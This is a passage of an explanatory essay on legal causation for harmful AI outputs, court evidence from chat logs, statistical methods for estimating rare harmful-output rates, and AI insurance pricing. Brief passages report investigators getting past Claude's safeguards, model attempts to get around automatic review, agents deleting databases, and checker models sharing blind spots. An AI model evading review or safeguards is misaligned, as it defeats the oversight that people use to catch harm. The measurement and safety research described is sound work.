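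This reading has a serious defense. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we can find out what a model might have answered to a different prompt by running it on that prompt, and that its answer to the original prompt has no bearing on the result. Beckers considers only changed prompts and leaves changed models for later work, but the same reasoning could extend to them.

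This fails as a test of legal responsibility because it doesn't distinguish a safer system from a more dangerous one. An assistant ten times as likely to leave out the warning would still have included it 99.999 percent of the time, so the man could use the same reasoning to prove that a worse product would have saved him.

*Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), a Pennsylvania streetcar case, gives courts a better approach. A motorman was driving through the borough in a violent windstorm, well above the limit of eight miles an hour, when a chestnut tree fell on his car and injured him. He sued the borough for leaving the tree standing. The borough replied that his speeding was the cause, since it had brought him under the tree as it fell. Justice Fell called this "the merest chance" and upheld the motorman's award, reasoning that the tree could as easily have hit a slow car and that a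 high speed might have carried the motorman past it. Justice Fell thought speed might have mattered if the tree had already been lying across the track and the motorman had been going too fast to stop.

Speeding makes it harder to stop, but it does not make trees more likely to fall on passing streetcars. Likewise, a change to the assistant that only produces a new draw is no more relevant to the man's injury than the motorman's speed was to his own in *Berry*. The change should count only to the extent that it makes a harmful draw less likely. This is an argument by analogy. No court is known to have ruled on the point for AI, and in *Berry* the injured person was the careless driver himself.

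### The share of the risk that a safer design removes

A better measure is the share of the harm rate that the safer design would remove:

(p₀ − p₁) / p₀

where p₀ is the harm rate of the system as sold and p₁ is the rate with the safer design. For the filter in the earlier example, which cuts the rate from 1 in a million to 0.4 in a million, the share is 60 percent, or six of the ten yearly injuries.

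The refund system from the first section shows where this number comes from. It denies a request when its random number is above 0.981, which happens 1.9 percent of the time. Suppose a safer version denies a request only when the number is above 0.9924, which happens 0.76 percent of the time. If the random number stays the same, a customer who drew 0.985 would no longer be denied, but one who drew 0.995 still would be. Of the random numbers that led to a denial in the old version, 60 percent would not lead to one in the safer version.

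Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues built a sampler for such comparisons in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024). It adds a random value to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the probabilities change but the random values don't, the sampler picks the same token unless that token's odds have fallen relative to another's. If a safer model lowers only the harmful token's odds, this method also gives a share of 60 percent. Whole answers are more complicated, because changing one token also affects the ones after it.

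*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives the mathematics behind the formula. It defines the *probability of necessity* as the chance that a harm would not have happened without its cause, given that both occurred. If the groups compared are otherwise alike, this probability is at least as large as the share, and it equals the share if the safer option never harms anyone whom the riskier one would have spared. Without the second condition, the probability could usually be anywhere from the share up to 100 percent.

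The redraw reading gives a figure close to 100 percent, which is within this range, and data on harm rates can never refute it. Beckers shows this with two models of one simple system that predict the same frequencies. In one model a different input would certainly have changed the outcome, while in the other it certainly would not have. Courts therefore need a legal reason to reject the redraw reading, and *Berry* provides one.

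The condition can also fail simply because a retrained model makes new mistakes. Suppose the new model gives 70 harmful answers a year instead of 100, but 40 of those are to questions that the old model answered safely. The harm rate has fallen by only 30 percent, yet the new model would have spared 70 of the 100 people who got harmful answers from the old one. A claimant could detect this by comparing the two models on his own question instead of across the whole service. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki 2012) shows more generally that information about the people in a study can narrow the range of possible values for the probability of causation.

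### The doubled-risk rule

The share is above 50 percent exactly when p₀ is more than twice p₁. Courts reached the same threshold in cases about toxic exposure, where nobody can tell whether a particular cancer came from a chemical or would have developed anyway. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) describes a 2004 case about silicone breast implants in which a federal court in California required proof of a doubled risk.

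A risk that more than doubles puts the probability of causation above 50 percent, but *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) points out that a smaller increase does not prove that the probability is below 50 percent. Tian and Pearl therefore call the doubled-risk rule a conservative reading of "more probable than not". The rule is only slightly conservative for an output filter, because a filter that only blocks answers will rarely turn a safe outcome into a harmful one.

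Applying the rule to AI in a design case requires comparing the assistant with the same assistant with the missing safeguard added. Toxic-exposure cases usually compare exposure with no exposure, but comparing an assistant with no assistant would blame the developer for risks that no reasonable design could remove.

### Two safeguards with opposite results

The 60 percent filter passes the test because each of the ten injured people can say that it would probably have prevented their injury. If leaving it out was a design defect, all ten win and the developer pays $5 million. That is more than the $3 million of harm the filter would have prevented, because four of the ten would have been injured anyway and nobody knows which four.

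Now suppose the missing safeguard is a different one that costs $1 million a year and cuts the harm rate by 30 percent. On its own, it would prevent three of the ten injuries, avoiding $1.5 million in losses, so a reasonable developer would buy it. But each of the ten injured people has only a 30 percent chance of being one of the three it would have protected. Every claim therefore fails under the share formula, and the developer owes nothing for omitting a safeguard that the risk-utility test required.

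| Missing safeguard | Yearly cost | Harm it would prevent | Chance it would have helped each claimant | Developer pays under the usual rule | Developer pays under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $2 million | $3 million | 60% | $5 million | $3 million |
| Other measure | $1 million | $1.5 million | 30% | Nothing | $1.5 million |

Claimants may be able to avoid this result by combining safeguards. Two independent measures that each cut the rate by 30 percent would together cut it by 51 percent, which is just enough. The second measure would still be worth its $1 million cost, since it would prevent $1.05 million of harm.

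An average can also hide differences between kinds of error. The filter that stops 60 percent of harmful outputs overall might stop 90 percent of harmful statements but only 40 percent of harmful omissions, which are harder to catch. Someone who received a wrong dose would then have a strong case, while the man whose answer left out a warning would lose.

The man also has to prove that a better answer would have kept him safe. If there is a 60 percent chance that the filter would have stopped the answer and an 80 percent chance that he would then have avoided the combination, the filter would have had only a 48 percent chance of preventing his injury. Some states make this easier to prove by presuming that people heed adequate warnings.

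Courts do not always require numerical proof of causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. The federal appeals court, citing *Berry*, allowed the trial judge to infer that the overdose caused the disease. It reasoned that an act is often careless because it raises the risk of a certain kind of harm, and that when such harm follows, a court may infer the connection. The 30 percent claimants could make the same argument, but the figures in their case suggest that the safeguard would probably not have helped, whereas nobody had good figures for the overdose in *Zuchowicz*.

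### Paying for a share of the harm

Under *proportional liability*, a defendant pays the full damages multiplied by the probability that its fault caused the injury. Each claimant would receive $300,000 for the missing filter or $150,000 for the other measure. The developer's total payments would then equal the harm the safeguard would have prevented.

American courts already do something similar in medical malpractice cases. Under the *loss-of-chance* doctrine, a patient whose doctor missed a treatable cancer can recover damages for the lost chance of survival, even if that chance was below 50 percent. Herbosch thinks courts should extend this doctrine and related theories to AI used in medicine. He notes that victims in other fields would still struggle, since courts have mostly confined these theories to malpractice.

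The usual way of calculating these damages would produce absurdly small awards for sampled outputs. Courts commonly subtract the patient's chance of survival after the mistake from the chance before it, and multiply the difference by the full damages. The filter would have raised the man's chance of a safe answer by only 0.6 in a million, so the award on damages of $500,000 would be 30 cents. To award $300,000, a court would have to start from the fact that the harmful answer occurred, as the share formula does.

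Critics object that proportional liability gives all ten people the same $300,000, although the filter would have prevented the harm to only six of them. Those six receive a total of $1.2 million too little, and the other four receive that much too much. The Texas Supreme Court rejected the loss-of-chance doctrine in *Kramer v. Lewisville Memorial Hospital* (1993), partly because it saw no principled way to confine it to medicine. Critics also argue that proportional liability would invite many small claims that need expensive experts. And if courts awarded partial damages when the probability that a safer system would have prevented the harm was below 50 percent, but kept full damages when it was above, developers would pay for more harm than they caused.

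In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), Britain's highest court refused to compensate a cancer patient whose chance of survival had fallen from 42 to 25 percent after a doctor's mistake. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the law treats everything as having a definite cause, even if nobody can discover it. This reasoning fits a missing filter, which would either have blocked the man's answer or let it through. It fits a retrained model less well, because what the new model would have answered depends on how one chooses to match its random draws with the old model's. The case for proportional liability is strongest for retrained models, because better evidence could not settle whether the new model would have prevented the harm.

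### Records of what the system did

When the proposed safeguard is a filter, the best evidence is whether it blocks the recorded answer, which engineers can test. The 60 percent average matters mainly when the answer is lost or nobody has built the filter yet.

The Raine family's case against OpenAI shows how detailed such records can be. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but scored his final image at 0 percent for self-harm risk. A better check of that image would have had one chance to help, while a rule that brought in a person after any score above 90 percent would have had 23. If those 23 chances were independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded, even if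 each had only a 30 percent probability of success. But repeated failures in one conversation probably share a cause, which would mean the chances were not independent.

Defendants can use the same logs. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* predicts that negligence and wrongful-death claims over chatbots will be decided on causation and will depend heavily on the facts of each case.

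A log of one conversation can't establish a harm rate, which requires a random sample of many conversations. Copyright cases have produced the first detailed rulings on such samples. In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, music publishers wanted evidence of how often Anthropic's Claude reproduced song lyrics. Both sides assumed that 0.006 percent of records were relevant. The publishers asked for 24.5 million records, which would give a margin of error of 5 percent of that rate, according to *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025). Anthropic offered 1 million, which would give a margin of 25 percent. The judge ordered 5 million, which gives a margin of about 11 percent.

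The litigation against OpenAI has used the same formula, with two samples of 5 million rows each (*Daily News LP v. Microsoft*). In another dispute, a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with users' identities removed, rejecting its proposal to search for relevant conversations instead (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Those logs came from tens of billions, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). A random sample is needed to estimate what fraction of all answers are harmful, although a keyword search may find more of the harmful ones.

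The medical assistant's harm rate is one-sixtieth of the rate in the *Concord* case, so the same precision would require about 300 million records, or three years of its answers. Courts have required companies to preserve data on that scale. Mealey's reported in *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026) that Anthropic must keep more than 500 million randomly selected records.

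Claimants also need the model itself. Testing a newer version reveals little about the one that caused the injury, so the developer should keep the old weights, the temperature, the hidden instructions and any documents the software retrieved. Chatzi and colleagues propose saving the state of the random-number generator at each token, which takes little memory. Engineers could then run a changed model with the same random numbers. Saving only the seed is not enough if the length of the text changes, because the random numbers no longer line up with the same tokens. If nobody saved the random values, engineers can try to infer them from the text, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes. But the result of the rerun depends partly on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens, so a court should not treat it as proof of what a different model would have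 produced.

Herbosch suggests that keeping logs could be part of a developer's duty of care. Shifting the burden of proof to the developer would also encourage logging, since a developer without records would struggle to defend itself. The EU's presumptions about defects and causation may have a similar effect.

### Asking the question again

The engineers asked the man's question once more and saw the warning. This shows little except that the assistant sometimes includes it. A harmless answer would be almost certain if the harm rate were one in a million, but it would still appear nine times in ten if the rate were 10 percent. The test does not show that the man invented the answer he reported or that a safer design would have helped him.

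A successful reproduction would be much stronger evidence. If the warning was missing again on the first attempt, either this was a one-in-a-million coincidence or the harm rate for that question was far higher than the developer thought.

Repeating the question makes the test useful when errors are fairly common. Suppose engineers ask it 100,000 times on each system, and the old system leaves out the warning 1,000 times and the safer one 400 times. The safer system would then prevent an estimated 60 percent of the omissions, with a 95 percent confidence range of about 55 to 64 percent, so the claimant passes the test. For a one-in-a-million error, the same precision would take a billion answers from each system. Even at a tenth of a cent per answer, that would cost $2 million, four times what he is claiming, so he would need one of the cheaper methods of estimating rare events.

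A party that tests an AI system for evidence may also have to disclose the tests that didn't produce any. In May 2025, the *Concord* judge treated the publishers' unsuccessful prompts and their temperature settings as protected attorney work product. By October, the publishers planned to argue that their investigators had got past Claude's safeguards. The judge then ordered the publishers to disclose how many of their prompts in the 5-million-record sample had produced lyrics and how many had not, according to Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025). She reasoned that if the publishers could show that the safeguards had failed, Anthropic was entitled to show how often they had worked. A lawyer who asks the man's question 100,000 times and presents three answers that lack the warning should therefore expect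 to tell the court about the other 99,997.

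## Measuring how often rare harmful outputs occur

The man with the two medicines would need a billion answers from each assistant to compare them precisely on his own question. A developer or an insurer needs fewer, since it mostly wants a rough harm rate for the whole service. Even a rough estimate is hard to get when the rate is about one in a million, as this example has assumed so far.

### Counting failures

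The simplest test is to draw n answers, read them and count the harmful ones. If there are none, the harm rate may still be above zero, but a high rate would have made a clean result unlikely. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate p at which n independent answers would all be safe only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 10,000 clean answers, a developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the rate assumed for the medical assistant. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean answers.

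An assistant with a true harmful-answer rate of one in a million has only a 5 percent chance of giving three million safe answers in a row. An assistant that is ten times safer would still fail this test about a quarter of the time. If one of the three million answers is harmful, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 1.6 in a million.

Developers sometimes report a zero without this bound. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, object that "zero is not a rate". They cite a study that found no cases of one type of misbehavior in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could be as high as one in 930. They also cite OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which gives 0.0 percent for attempts to get around an automatic review. An insurer needs to know how many samples produced such a figure.

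Estimating a rate takes more data than bounding it. For a standard error of 10 percent of the rate, testers need to see about 100 harmful answers. If one answer in a million is harmful, that takes about 100 million samples, or a year of the assistant's output. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a failure that happens once in a billion runs requires about 100 billion samples.

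Generating the answers often costs less than grading them. At a tenth of a cent each, three million answers cost $3,000, which is very little for a developer facing $5 million a year in injuries. Having a nurse read them at $2 each would cost $6 million, so in practice a second model grades them. Cheaper methods of generation are most useful when testers want a separate rate for each question, because three million answers to each of 1,000 questions would cost $3 million.

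### Sampling from a worse model

*Importance sampling* learns more from each answer. Testers draw answers from a stand-in model that fails often, then correct for having used the wrong model. If the stand-in gives a particular harmful answer 100,000 times as often as the real model does, each appearance of that answer counts for only 1/100,000. The formula, as Angell and colleagues apply it, is

estimated harm rate = (1/k) × Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

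where k is the number of answers drawn from the stand-in, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer i is harmful and 0 if it is safe. The real model would give that answer with probability p(xᵢ), and the stand-in with probability q(xᵢ). Software can calculate both by multiplying token probabilities, so nobody has to wait for the real model to produce the answer by chance.

Suppose the assistant can get the man's question wrong in only one way, by giving a particular answer without the warning, and does so one time in a million. The stand-in gives the same answer one time in ten, so about 100 of its 1,000 answers will lack the warning. Each of these has a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.1, or 1/100,000. Adding the 100 weights and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of one in a million, which is about as precise as an estimate from 100 million answers by the assistant itself.

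Real models are far less tidy than this, and the published savings are smaller. Angell and colleagues began with plain repeated sampling. They took 313 queries from StrongREJECT, a public collection of requests for harmful help, and drew 10,000 answers to each from five small open models at temperature 1. A grading model judged which answers were harmful. For comparison, they took one greedy answer to each query.

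| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of queries that produced a harmful answer at least once, whether that happened once or 5,000 times. This figure is sensitive to grading errors. If the grading model wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of queries with only safe answers would appear in the right-hand column. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than this, at least on that model's answers. The main finding, that a single answer to each query reveals very little about these models, still seems sound.

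Angell and colleagues then estimated the same probabilities by importance sampling. Their estimates from 1,000 of the stand-in's answers mostly agreed with the brute-force figures from 10,000 answers. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and about 500 were enough to estimate a rate near one in 10,000. They couldn't use the brute-force figures to check estimates for much rarer outputs, so the method remains untested against real data at one in a million.

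### When the stand-in fails differently

Importance sampling estimates the rate of harmful answers correctly on average if the stand-in model it samples from can produce every harmful answer that the real model can, but the estimate from a single test can still be badly wrong.

Suppose the assistant can fail the man in two ways, each with a probability of one in two million. It can leave out the warning or confuse one of his medicines with another that has a similar name. The stand-in leaves out the warning one time in ten but confuses the names only once in a million. In 999 out of 1,000 tests of 1,000 answers each, the confusion never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining test it appears once, with a weight of one half, and the estimate is about 500 times too high. The testers would have no obvious way to tell that the usual result was too low.

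When Reichherzer and colleagues used reweighting to estimate how often a model wrote insecure code, one estimate was 77 times too low and another was 11 times too high, because the stand-in had rarely or never written the faulty programs that mattered. Their method extrapolates a trend instead, and 37 of its 41 estimates fell within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates down to about one in 10,000 and sometimes lower. They tested it on short pieces of code from one model with eight billion parameters, so it may not do as well on medical advice.

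Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures*, also extrapolate a trend. On a small model, their method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain testing to distinguish requests the model never complied with in 100,000 attempts from those it complied with at least once. This helps find dangerous queries, but an insurer needs to know how often the model complies. The authors warn that the trend is an empirical regularity that may not hold elsewhere.

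In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead keep the real model, but periodically copy partial answers that seem to be heading toward harm and drop some of the others, adjusting the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. On three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, their estimates missed the reference rates by 14 to 26 percent. Angell and colleagues' method missed by 31, 44 and 129 percent with the same number of samples. Either method would be accurate enough for an insurer that doesn't know whether a rate is one in 100,000 or one in ten million. But the reference rates in this test ranged from about one in 400 to one in 26, so these failures were common compared with the medical assistant's.

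Yang and colleagues have estimated the probabilities of the rarest events so far, down to one in a billion. They could check their estimates because the models were small and the events were simple, such as whether a chosen token appears in a text of at most 50 tokens. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95 percent of repeated estimates on the smaller model typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. They also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which never produced any of their events rarer than about one in 100,000.

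Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, find the same split among the methods they compare: some give estimates of zero for the rarest events, while others tend to overestimate. Which is better depends on the consequences of each kind of error. An insurer setting a premium would usually prefer an estimate that errs high, while a developer deciding whether to withdraw a useful product may want one that is right on average.

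### Small changes in wording

Angell and colleagues also asked another model to reword 309 of their queries, 25 times each, without changing the meaning. The harm rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28 percent for the worst of the 25 versions. Plain sampling from the riskiest rewordings agreed with their estimates, but the rate of one in eight million was far too low for them to check this way.

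A test of the man's question should therefore use his exact words. If the engineers type a cleaner version and find a rate of one in a million, the rate for his own phrasing could still be one in a thousand. A test set for the whole service has to include the ways people really write, with typos and half-remembered drug names.

### Forecasting the worst query

Even good estimates for the tested queries don't cover the 100 million others the assistant will receive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Anthropic, had already tried to predict what happens beyond the test set in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They give each query its own probability of producing a harmful answer. In a large deployment, much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test set is unlikely to contain them.

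*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall along a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × score(n) + b

Here score(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then use the line to predict score(n) for a much larger n.

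If the riskiest query in n has a harm rate of one in 10ᵏ, each tenfold increase in n multiplies k by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a rate of one in a million (k = 6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a rate of one in 10,000 (k = 4). Each tenfold increase then reduces k by a third, so the riskiest query in 10,000 should have a rate of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. Testers could make this forecast without seeing any harmful answers, provided they could calculate the small probabilities.

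Jones and colleagues tested the method on machine-written requests for help with dangerous substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the riskiest query in 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That share was 72 percent across all the test and deployment sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumes a bell-shaped distribution of scores.

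An insurer would care more about another forecast by Jones and colleagues, the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets one answer. Their forecasts of this chance from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. To save computation, they also mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text, not of every answer that would do the same damage. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the total probability of all such answers, then used those estimates in a similar forecast. Using 30 percent of their reworded queries, they predicted the worst risks in the other 70 percent fairly well.

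*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows mathematically that these forecasts usually err on the high side, which is the safer direction. But forecasts can be too low when a rare group of queries has an unusually high failure rate and the test set contains none of them.

Suppose one question in 50,000 concerns a newly approved medicine, and an assistant gets 5 percent of these questions dangerously wrong but answers all others safely. A test set of 1,000 questions has a 98 percent chance of containing none about the medicine, in which case the test would find no harmful answers. In a year of 100 million questions, about 2,000 would concern the medicine, and about 100 of the answers would be harmful.

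This research began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. They estimated how often tiny models of one to four layers would output a particular token, at rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and checked the results against more than four billion random inputs. The models ran at temperature zero, so all the randomness came from the inputs. Importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods that do not have to find a failing input, because finding one may sometimes be too hard. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the same reason, noting that there are too many possible inputs to search them all.

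### Reasoning, conversations and agents

Most of these results concern one short answer to one question, but many current systems hold long conversations, carry out tasks as agents, or write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their formula to a reasoning model, but they leave the experiments to future work. Long answers are a serious obstacle because an answer's weight is a product with one factor for every token. If the real model and the stand-in differ by 1 percent at each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. A few answers then dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem for agents. They cite agents that delete databases or make irreversible payments as their motivation, but they tested only short texts.

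Conversations add a second source of chance, since what the user writes next depends on the last answer. Testers have to simulate the user or make assumptions about the user population. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a given fraction of users is hostile and estimates how often a chatbot breaks its safety rules at each of five turns. When at least one user in 1,000 was hostile, its estimates came within 2.6 percent of the reference values on average. But those values were themselves uncertain by about 28 percent, so the real accuracy is probably worse. An insurer would have to supply the fraction of hostile users, which is hard to know for a new product.

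*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that multiplying step reliabilities to get an agent's reliability on a whole task requires each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. Using each step's overall success rate instead makes the agent look less reliable than it is if the same tasks tend to go wrong at several steps. For example, fifty steps that each succeed 99.9 percent of the time would give 95.1 percent for the whole task, but the true figure would be higher if failures cluster in this way. Correcting this requires labeled runs from real use, and the paper notes that direct measurements in deployed agents are scarce.

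Failures with a shared cause can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 tasks, and a second model that checks its work misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If the errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in a million tasks. If the checker is a copy of the same model with the same blind spots, the rate could be close to one in 1,000. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) lists such shared failures among the main obstacles to certifying agents.

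### What an insurer or a court still lacks

An outsider who can only send questions to a commercial model is mostly limited to counting failures. Angell and colleagues need the model's weights, Liu and colleagues use its internal states, and Reichherzer and colleagues need every token probability from two versions of the model. The developer could run the tests itself and share the results, but it benefits from a low estimate, and a high one may later be used as evidence against it. An independent auditor with confidential access to the weights would be more convincing, and a court could order a similar audit.

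The test questions are a larger problem. Most published rates measure how often a model agrees to a harmful request, but the man asked an innocent question and got a bad answer. Angell and colleagues did include 20 innocent questions that might lead a model to flatter the user and 20 that might lead it to make things up. They say a realistic model of ordinary users would be an extremely valuable next step. A developer with an existing service can do better by sampling its own logs. The medical assistant gives three million answers every 11 days, so a test of that size needs no invented questions. A new product has no logs, and an insurer may have to price coverage for it before it has any users.

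Grading errors also matter more as harm becomes rarer. A grading model that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 will raise about 300 false alarms among three million answers, alongside perhaps three real ones. People can check 300 answers for $600. Missed harm is worse, because nobody will check the answers that the grading model passes. If it misses half of all harmful answers, three million apparently clean ones show only that the rate is below two in a million, and drawing more samples won't reveal the mistake. Omitted warnings are probably among the hardest errors for a grading model to catch, as they are for an output filter.

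A court may also define harm more broadly than the developer did. Liu and colleagues tested reusing old samples after widening the definition. With a small story-writing model, Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the rate by 58 percent under the widest definition, because its stand-in had concentrated on the original kind of harm. Liu and colleagues' own samples remained usable. A developer that wants its test results to remain usable in a lawsuit should therefore also keep a plain random sample.

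A measured rate also applies to only one version of a model. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' coding tasks, the failure rate fell from 2.9 percent to about one in 5,000 between two versions that were two training steps apart. That training aimed to reduce the failure, so most updates will change the rate less, but an update can also raise it. The paper on three-layer architecture says that developers must measure such probabilities again whenever they update or replace the model. For the medical assistant, the developer could test three million new answers after each update and investigate whenever it found seven or more harmful ones. This would catch a tripling of the harm rate about four times in five, with a false alarm about one time in thirty.

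None of these methods measures how often a harmful answer injures someone. The medical example assumes that one in ten does, which gives ten injuries and $5 million a year. At the same harm rate, the yearly cost would be $500,000 if the true share were one in 100 and $15 million if it were three in ten. A developer could contact the people who received harmful answers and ask what they did next. But finding all 100 of them in a year would mean grading 100 million answers, and even if ten of them had been injured, the true share could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent.

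## Turning a harm rate into an insurance premium

An insurer has to quote a premium for the medical assistant even though nobody knows exactly how often its answers are harmful or how many of those answers injure someone. The insurer starts with the expected loss and adds *loadings*, which are amounts for its running costs, possible errors in its estimate, and the capital it must hold in case of a year of unusually high claims.

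### From answers to a premium

The expected loss is exposure times claim frequency times severity. *Exposure* is the amount of activity the policy covers, here 100 million answers a year. *Claim frequency* is the number of claims per unit of exposure, here one per ten million answers, or ten a year. *Severity* is the cost of a claim, here $500,000. The expected loss is therefore $5 million a year.

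Insurers often estimate exposure from a company's revenue or size. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring use of the AI system directly, as some insurers of commercial vehicles do by collecting driving data. This makes sense for the assistant, because doubling its traffic would double its expected injuries even if revenue stayed the same. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, so he has a stake in the market the report advocates. His many coauthors include staff of other insurers and of Anthropic and OpenAI.

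Claim frequency depends on the law as well as the model. If courts required proof of a safer design, the ten injuries might produce no successful claims, although the insurer would probably still pay for lawyers.

An insurer can estimate severity from the cost of similar injuries that don't involve AI, as Trout and colleagues suggest. Claims against AI companies are a poorer guide because there are so few. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a survey of 26 insurance products and exclusions, found no published claims history for any of the policies that expressly cover AI. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers barely appear.

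Suppose the insurer covers the whole loss, with no deductible or limit. It wants enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, the standard that EU law sets for insurers, and its investors want a return of 10 percent a year on that capital. Expenses and profit take a quarter of the premium. The price is then:

premium = (expected loss + uncertainty loading + cost of capital) ÷ (1 − 0.25)

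If the insurer knows the harm rate exactly, its losses vary only because the outputs are sampled randomly. The 1-in-200 year has 19 injuries instead of the expected ten and costs $9.5 million, so the insurer needs $4.5 million beyond the expected loss. If the insurer is instead uncertain about the rate, and that uncertainty follows an exponential distribution with a standard deviation equal to the estimated rate, the 1-in-200 year has 55 injuries and the insurer needs $22.5 million beyond the expected loss. It might also add $1 million in case its estimate is too low. Buyers tend to choose the cheapest quote, which often comes from the insurer that has underestimated the risk the most.

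| | Harm rate known | Harm rate uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $5.00 million | $5.00 million |
| Uncertainty loading | none | $1.00 million |
| Cost of capital | $0.45 million | $2.25 million |
| Expenses and profit | $1.82 million | $2.75 million |
| Premium | $7.27 million | $11.00 million |

The expected number of injuries is the same in both columns. The developer pays an extra 3.7 cents per answer because nobody has measured the harm rate well.

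These premiums are about 1.5 and 2.2 times the expected loss. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a computer simulation of companies adopting AI, uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95 to cover ordinary and extreme losses, expenses and capital. The simulation assumes this multiplier, so it isn't evidence of what insurers charge.

### Which randomness an insurer can pool

If an insurer knows the harm rate and the draws are independent, the number of claims in a year has a variance equal to its mean, m. The standard deviation is therefore √m, which is 1/√m as a fraction of the mean. For one policyholder with ten expected claims, this is 32 percent. If the insurer covers 100 such policyholders, it expects 1,000 claims and the figure falls to 3 percent, because the random variation mostly cancels out.

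An unknown rate behaves differently. Suppose the 100 policyholders are deployers that all use the same model. Let v be the insurer's uncertainty about the shared rate, measured as a standard deviation divided by the rate. The variance of the total count is then about

m + m²v²

The first term comes from the random draws and the second from the unknown rate. When m grows a hundredfold, the first term grows a hundredfold and the second ten-thousandfold. The relative variation is √(1/m + v²), which never falls below v however many policies the insurer sells. If v is 100 percent:

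| | One policyholder | 100 policyholders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate known | 32% | 3% |
| Rate uncertain, separate for each policyholder | 105% | 10% |
| Rate uncertain, shared by all | 105% | 100% |

Actuaries call the variation from the random draws "process risk" and the variation from the unknown rate "parameter risk". They have long studied shared parameters. Meyers (2007), in *The Common Shock Model for Correlated Insurance Losses*, links losses from different lines of insurance through a common change in the parameters of each line's loss model.

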